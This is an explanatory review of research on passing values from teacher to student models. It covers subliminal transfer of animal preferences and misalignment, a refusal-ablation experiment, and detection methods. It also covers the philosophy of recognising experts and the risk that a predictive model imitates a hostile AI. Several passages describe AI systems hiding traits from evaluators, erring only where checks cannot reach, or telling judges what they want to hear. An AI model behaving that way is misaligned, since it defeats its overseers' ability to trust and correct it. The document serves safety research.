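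The researchers tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, excluded two, and found an effect in 17. The effects were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the student named the animal no more often in its answers. When the judge came from a different model family, the researchers detected no effect. They also report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers influenced what students said. The result matters because developers often use language models as judges, but a score for a whole answer seems to pass on traits much more weakly than a score for every word.

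### Worse teachers and longer chains

*How much* of a trait passes could depend on how strongly the teacher has it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measures this for the willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers found the direction in each teacher's internal activity that produces refusals, and subtracted it at increasing strengths. Each teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded:

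| Strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The researchers compare the student with the teacher by dividing the student's increase by the teacher's. At the greatest strength, the Qwen student's increase is 54 points (from 6 to 60) and the teacher's is 88 (from 4 to 92), a ratio of 0.61. The ratio for Qwen rises steadily from 0.32 to this value. For Llama-2, it stays near zero until the teacher has lost nearly all of its restraint, then jumps to 0.25 and 0.32.

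The students in the top row trained on answers from an unaltered teacher and stayed safe, so training on harmless data alone can't explain the losses. But the researchers filtered the answers only for broken text, not for traces of the trait. A teacher without refusals may leave out warnings or adopt an eager tone, and a student could learn from these visible differences in the text. The researchers also didn't test a random direction, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher does similar damage. Still, a mildly compromised teacher can be nearly harmless to one student and quite harmful to another, so a developer can't assume that a small flaw in the teacher will stay small or disappear in the student.

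Models increasingly learn from models that learned from other models. Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten such generations, training each one from a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 only on numbers generated by the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Its students did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1% of the time, while the original model never did. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate. In this chain, an error that nobody was trying to correct therefore shrank with each copy. This is mildly encouraging for methods such as iterated amplification, but those methods add a new amplified teacher at every round, and this experiment did not.

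Vo and colleagues picked two of their three starting teachers because those two produced usable numbers, so the rates may be higher than usual. Some other teachers wrote so much besides numbers that the filter removed about 98% of their output.

They also found that a student can have the trait without showing it in its answers. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the owl direction on every question. They then added this student's shift to the original model, which began to mention owls even without the system prompt. An evaluator who saw only the student's answers without the system prompt would have concluded that the trait had died out.

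### Attempts to stop or detect it

Several groups published possible remedies in September and October 2026. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalise the student for drifting from its original version early in training. The penalty is the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities to the student's. It stays at full strength for the first third of training and then fades to zero. They reason that the student picks up the hidden trait early and can learn the task later.

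They tested five models trained on maths reasoning from teachers that favoured a particular animal. On average, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 points and maths accuracy by 23.0 points. With the penalty, the increases were 0.9 and 22.2 points. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, as did rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. The penalty's effect on maths varied between models, and one Llama model lost more than 7 points of its improvement.

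In a second test, the teacher reasoned in French and the student answered questions in English. Ordinary training made the student answer in French about 75% of the time. The penalty kept that rate at 5.5%, the same as before training, but maths accuracy rose to 52% rather than 59%. The French is visible in this data, so the penalty seems to block traits the task doesn't need, whether or not a reader could see them. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to pass on misalignment but couldn't do so reliably in their models, so there is no evidence yet that the penalty would stop it.

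Hu and colleagues try to identify the trait before anyone trains on the data. If a teacher wrote the data under some instruction, no other instruction makes the data more probable on average, because the expected loss for an instruction s is:

constant + KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ probabilities under s)

The second term is zero when s is the original instruction. There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so SALVE first learns a string of artificial tokens that makes the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its instructions in words, and builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that fit the data best. On numbers from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced an instruction that named the right animal. Most earlier methods never produced one, and the best did so in 7 runs.

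SALVE also worked when other data diluted the numbers, as long as the mixture still changed the student. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. This limitation matters because a real teacher's values come from long training and may not fit into a few sentences.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights. One teacher writes data for several tasks, and a separate copy of the base model trains on each. The skills that the copies learn differ from task to task, but the trait should be much the same in all of them. Their method, STIFLE, therefore looks for the change that is most consistent across the copies:

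û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S describes how the changes vary around that average. Suppose the trait has an average size of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while a skill has an average size of 5 and a variance of 4, and the two vary independently. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

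The researchers used ten tasks, including summaries of news stories and lists of minerals, and found that animal preferences transferred in all of them. Removing the estimated direction eliminated the preference with little loss of skill. Moving the weights far along that direction made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, so an investigator could discover the trait without knowing what to test for.

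Egan and colleagues argue that a trait their method misses would be mostly harmless, because a trait that varies between tasks won't reliably appear in the student. This is too optimistic, because a model that behaved badly only when it wrote code for a bank would have a very inconsistent trait that was still very dangerous. They acknowledge that they haven't tested traits that depend on the situation. They used a single Qwen model, LoRA and animal preferences. They also gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, which favours a method that detects consistent traits.

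The method also doesn't distinguish good traits from bad ones. If a teacher was careful and honest in everything it wrote, those traits would be as consistent as a love of owls. A developer who removed every consistent direction might remove traits the student should have inherited, so someone still has to recognise each trait and decide whether to keep it.

### From a favourite animal to a set of values

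Cloud and his colleagues accept that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits, and that it remains unclear how more complex traits would be passed on. The students may not even acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that every teacher in the usual experiments likes its animal, so a student primed to think of owls, but not to like them, would give much the same answers.

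The evidence is mixed on whether students acquire the teacher's actual preference. Blank and her colleagues report that a cat-loving student never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference. But when Kim and Choi told their judges to hate an animal instead of loving it, the judges mostly kept the same bias towards larger or smaller numbers. Most of that bias came just from including the animal's name in the instruction. In a follow-up on six of their set-ups, the trait passed in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate it, and in two when the instruction mentioned the animal neutrally. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students often move towards traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own. Training that confuses loving with hating, or one trait with related ones, would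 be a poor way to pass on a moral outlook.

Unlike a favourite animal, values also depend on circumstances. A scrupulous adviser keeps a client's secrets unless somebody's life is in danger. If Blank and her colleagues are right, the traits that pass on best act like one constant push on the model's activity, and instructions that don't work this way fail to pass on. A general tendency towards caution or malice might work this way, but a considered judgement about when to make an exception probably wouldn't.

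The misalignment experiments are closer to testing real values, since misalignment affects answers to many kinds of question. They make it plausible that a teacher's general good or ill will can pass to a student through harmless data. But the researchers produced the misalignment by narrow training, which Marks and his colleagues would describe as selecting a malicious character that the base model already contains. A student with the same base model contains the same character, so a faint signal may be enough to select it. If no existing character shared the teacher's values, the teacher would have to pass on much more information.

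Subliminal learning is even less useful when the teacher is superior to the student, because the two often don't share a base model. A human teacher has no base model, and a much stronger AI often has a different one. Where teacher and student do share one, subliminal learning gives a developer good reason to investigate the teacher as well as its data, but no reason to expect a wise teacher's values to transfer on their own.

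## Learning from a teacher whose values cannot be checked

A developer who wants a student to gain good values as well as skill must first find a teacher that has both. If the teacher is wiser than the people assessing it, its best answers may be the ones they don't understand or think are mistaken. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

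### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople can only trust experts blindly. Goldman thought they could do better, and he listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- the opinions of people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials
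- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's past record

A layperson could also try to settle the question alone, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that the experts' training gives them a large advantage in answering it.

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and a rival doesn't. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that an expert is practiced at debating. This warning matters even more for language models, which can write fluently about subjects they get wrong.

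Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. A language model has no financial interests, but people can ask what its training rewarded. If it rewarded pleasing users, users should be more suspicious when the model agrees with them.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a layperson's best evidence. Even in a subject they don't know, laypeople can check some answers later. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Anyone can also tell whether an air conditioner works after a repair. Once an expert has been right often enough, it is also reasonable to give some trust to the people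 that expert trains or recommends.

This works well for a teacher's skill but less well for its values, because many moral questions never become easy to mark. No later event will show whether someone was right to break a promise to a dying friend. Also, an agent can't keep predicting eclipses correctly without knowing some astronomy, but it can pass a test of values without having good values if it knows what a good agent would do, and a more capable teacher is more likely to know that.

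### Recognising moral wisdom

Philosophers call the moral version of this difficulty the *credentials problem*. People who need a moral expert, unlike those who already understand morality very well, can't tell whether the advice they receive about a hard case is correct. So they may be unable to identify moral experts, even if such experts exist. Someone might also give excellent moral advice without caring about following it.

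Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, reply to philosophers who think that deferring to experts is reasonable in other subjects but out of place in morality. They argue that the case for this view seems stronger than it is because it concentrates on verdicts about what is right, all things considered. Narrower moral skills may be easier to recognise. For example, a manager may not notice that a joke humiliated a colleague, but once someone points it out, the manager can check by asking the colleague. A teacher could build a good record of noticing such things, but that record wouldn't show whether the teacher gives humiliation the right weight against other considerations.

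*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory. If so, people could examine a teacher's theory as well as its verdicts. But they would have to recognise the best theory, which may be no easier than recognising the best advice.

*Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) defines moral concepts by reference to exemplars of goodness, whom we identify directly through admiration rather than through a description. Similarly, people could point to water long before they knew what it was made of. *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (Zagzebski, 2013) specifies that the admiration should be reflective. If Zagzebski is right, people can recognise a wiser person without being able to check that person's advice.

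One objection to the theory is that what people admire varies between cultures and periods. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, has other worries and prefers an account based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, roughly a fair-minded observer with no personal stake. Someone who admires a chatbot that keeps praising them could ask whether such an observer would admire it too.

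Even an impartial observer can be misled by admirable behavior when the agent gives up nothing by behaving well. We admire people who hid refugees partly because they risked their lives, and few people would take that risk without caring about the refugees. A language model usually gives up nothing when it writes a noble answer, and its developers may have trained it on ratings that reward such answers. Admiration is therefore weaker evidence about a model's values than about a person's, unless the model has behaved well when doing so meant failing at its task.

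### A thousand good answers

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a teacher has good values. The teacher then gives 1,000 answers that the developer can check, and all of them are good. If a well-motivated teacher would always pass these checks, Bayes' rule gives:

P(good values | passes) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × q)

Here q is the chance that a badly motivated teacher would also pass every check. If it would visibly err in 1% of its answers, q is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the probability that the teacher has good values rises from 80% to 99.999%. But if it would err only where nobody can check, q is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

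The developer probably doesn't know which kind of bad teacher to expect. The table shows how the result depends on the share of badly motivated teachers that err only where nobody can check, if the rest err visibly 1% of the time:

| Share that err only where nobody can check | Probability of good values after 1,000 good answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.999% |
| One in ten | 97.6% |
| Half | 88.9% |
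| All | 80% |

More checks of the same kind would hardly change the last three rows. To overcome these limits, the developer needs to check questions it could not check before, or find evidence other than the teacher's answers.

A teacher can err selectively like this without intending to deceive. If its training rewarded answers its judges liked, it may have learned to be correct where they can spot mistakes and merely persuasive elsewhere.

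A perfect record can be evidence of bad values when the teacher is wiser than its judges. Suppose the judges are wrong about 1% of the questions and count an answer as good only if they agree with it. A wise and honest teacher would disagree with them about ten times in 1,000 answers, so its chance of a perfect record is about 0.00004. If every badly motivated teacher tells the judges what they want to hear, and so always gets a perfect record, then a perfect record would lower the probability that the teacher has good values from 80% to about 0.02%.

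This example is extreme, but it shows why judges shouldn't treat every disagreement as a failure. They can learn more by recording disagreements and waiting to see which ones later events settle, as in Goldman's eclipse example.

### Predicting an author too capable to be human

Sometimes the teacher doesn't exist, and the student has to predict what it would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a language model that predicts what text would appear in a given setting. A user can get better text by describing a setting in which a better author would have written it. For example, when the researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least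 appeared to attempt a solution.

Imitation becomes risky when users ask a model for work so good that a human probably didn't write it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess had most likely been played by two exceptional people. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a model asked for extraordinary research might predict what an AI would write, and nobody knows what that AI's values would be.

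This can happen quickly. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a document coming from a superhuman AI, and a probability of one half to each of that AI's documents meeting whatever standard the user asks for.

| Share of human documents that reach the standard | Chance that an AI wrote a document of this standard |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% |

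Hubinger and his colleagues saw a possible sign of this in GPT-3.5. It wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name at the beginning instead, it gave "Sophia". The model may have inferred from its own text that the author was an AI, but its training as an assistant could also explain the result.

The predicted AI might be hostile and write text designed to manipulate its readers. The student's best guess at such text could do harm even if the student isn't superhuman and has never read anything by a hostile AI, as long as it understands that one could exist. Hubinger and colleagues note that asking for such work is safe only if future AIs are likely to be safe anyway.

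Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways to keep the model predicting people:

| Proposal | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|
| Describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for example after a war or the loss of chip factories | The model may still suspect that a hostile AI already exists |
| Train only on older data and ask only about the past | The model has less to learn from and fewer uses |
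| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some will probably get through, and an AI could also influence what people write |
| Ask many separate questions about short periods of work | The model can't build on its earlier answers |
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers take this form |

The weakness in the first row limits any request for unusual text. A powerful hostile AI could fake almost any evidence, so its existence would explain almost any document. If the model gives such an AI a probability of one in 10,000, a request for something less likely than that will usually lead the model to predict what the hostile AI would write.

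Asking many separate questions has another drawback. If each answer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, the developer should expect about one such answer in every 1,000. A majority vote among similar answers would help only if producing a single hostile answer isn't itself a disaster.

The remaining proposal, from Hubinger and colleagues, is to limit requests to what some group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They would make requests gradually more ambitious and stop when the answers no longer improved, because going further would add risk without benefit.

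Under this limit, if a model could do work beyond the reach of any group of people, the developer would have to leave that ability unused. The researchers accept that their approach therefore stops working for very capable models. They hoped that the first models able to transform society would stay below the limit, and that people could use those models to make the next ones safe.

The problem applies only to models that still behave as predictors. Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure whether models also trained on human ratings do. If that training gives a model a stable character, a request for better work might just make the same character try harder. It is less clear what would happen if the request went far beyond what that character could plausibly do.

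### A weaker teacher with known values

A developer can make a similar trade with a real teacher by choosing one that people can understand. This protects against harmful aims hidden in answers too difficult for anyone to judge. A person or a small, well-tested model may qualify, and amplification is meant to make such a teacher more capable while people can still check its values.

A student that learns from a weaker teacher loses skill, as Pathmanathan and Huang found. The developer could try to restore it with reinforcement learning, but this could also change the values the student copied, which were the reason for choosing that teacher.

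A more capable student could correct the teacher's mistakes, but the developer would then have to check both the teacher's values and the student's interpretation of what the teacher wanted.

### Finding the good teachers in a crowd

When a dataset records many people or systems, a developer can try to copy only those who behave well. This is difficult if the records show how each group did but not who was responsible. Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024), in *Select to Perfect*, solve this with a measure they call the *Exchange Value*. It is the expected change in a group's score when one agent replaces another chosen at random. If groups always have the same size, this comes to:

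Exchange Value of an agent = average score of groups with the agent − average score of groups without it

For example, four drivers take turns sharing a road in pairs. Ana causes three incidents every time, and the others cause none. If each incident subtracts a point, pairs with Ana average −3 and pairs without her average 0, so her Exchange Value is the difference, −3. Ben's pairs average −1, because one of his three partners is Ana, while pairs without him average −2. His Exchange Value is therefore +1, as it is for the other two drivers.

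The student then learns by behaviour cloning, but only from agents whose Exchange Value is above a threshold. It can still learn how Ben drives when Ana is nearby, because it copies only Ben's actions. If the developer instead threw away every recording with an incident, the student would have no examples of how a careful driver behaves around a dangerous one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method on several games, including Overcooked, in which two players prepare soup together. In some of the data, a quarter of the simulated players worked against their partners. The figures are average scores:

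| Kitchen and players | Copy everyone | Copy the best games | Copy the best players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room, some saboteurs | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Ring-shaped room, some saboteurs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Cramped room, people | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| Ring-shaped room, people | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |

Selecting players gave the best average in three of the four cases. The improvements with human players were fairly small, but that dataset was harder to use because every player had a new identity in each game. The researchers had to group players by behavior before estimating their contributions.

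This method protects against teachers who visibly make things worse. It discards part of the data, since the researchers copied only the better half of the Overcooked players, the top third in a StarCraft task and the top tenth in a game about sharing a limited resource. It also assumes that each agent behaves much the same way in every recording and that someone has supplied a score for what is desirable.

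Those assumptions matter most when nobody can check the teachers' values. An agent that behaves well when its effect shows in the score, and badly otherwise, will have a high Exchange Value. Selecting the top tenth by Exchange Value could then give the student a group of teachers with a larger share of such agents than the original population had.

### Several teachers

Consulting several teachers protects against a flaw that only one of them has, but the protection depends on how independent they are. Goldman worked this out for human experts. Let X mean that one expert believes a claim H, and Y that another does. Their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by:

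[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The second bracket is 1 if the other expert is as likely to agree with the first when H is false as when H is true, and the agreement then adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose number gives no extra reason to believe what the guru says.

Suppose each of several advisers approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and half of all plans are good. Approval from one adviser raises the chance that a plan is good to 75%. If two independent advisers approve, the chance is 90%, and if three do, it is 96%. If the second and third advisers just repeat the first, it stays at 75%.

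Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement does seem able to provide some evidence in some cases. If three companies test many models and each chooses the same one as a teacher, their choices are evidence that it did well in their tests. But the students' later agreement with that teacher would add little evidence.

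AI teachers are often less independent of one another than they look, because their developers may have trained them on much of the same web text, and sometimes on other models' outputs. Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole field is hard for an outsider to detect. A bias shared by most language models would be hard to detect for the same reason.

Developers also need a rule for when the student's teachers disagree. A cautious one is to let any teacher veto an action. Suppose there are three teachers, each with an independent 80% chance of having good values, and a good teacher always vetoes a harmful action. A harmful action can then get through only if all three teachers are bad, which has a probability of 0.8%. If their flaws come from the same source, that probability could be as high as 20%.

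The drawback is that there is a 49% chance that at least one teacher is bad and can block useful actions. Even good teachers may veto a useful action if only a wiser teacher understands its value. A majority vote can reject such actions too, so using several teachers makes the student safer partly by preventing it from learning what only the wisest one could teach.

### Different base models

Using different base models for the teacher and student gives some protection against the student picking up the teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, since this transfer is strongest when the two share a base model. This precaution is easy to take when the training data are numbers, code or maths solutions.

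Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's doesn't help if the teacher's bad values are visible in its answers, or if they influence its advice in ways that any model could learn. It also rules out the common practice of merging specialists into a student that shares their base model. The hidden transfer can carry good traits as well as bad ones, so a developer who blocks it has to teach the good traits another way.
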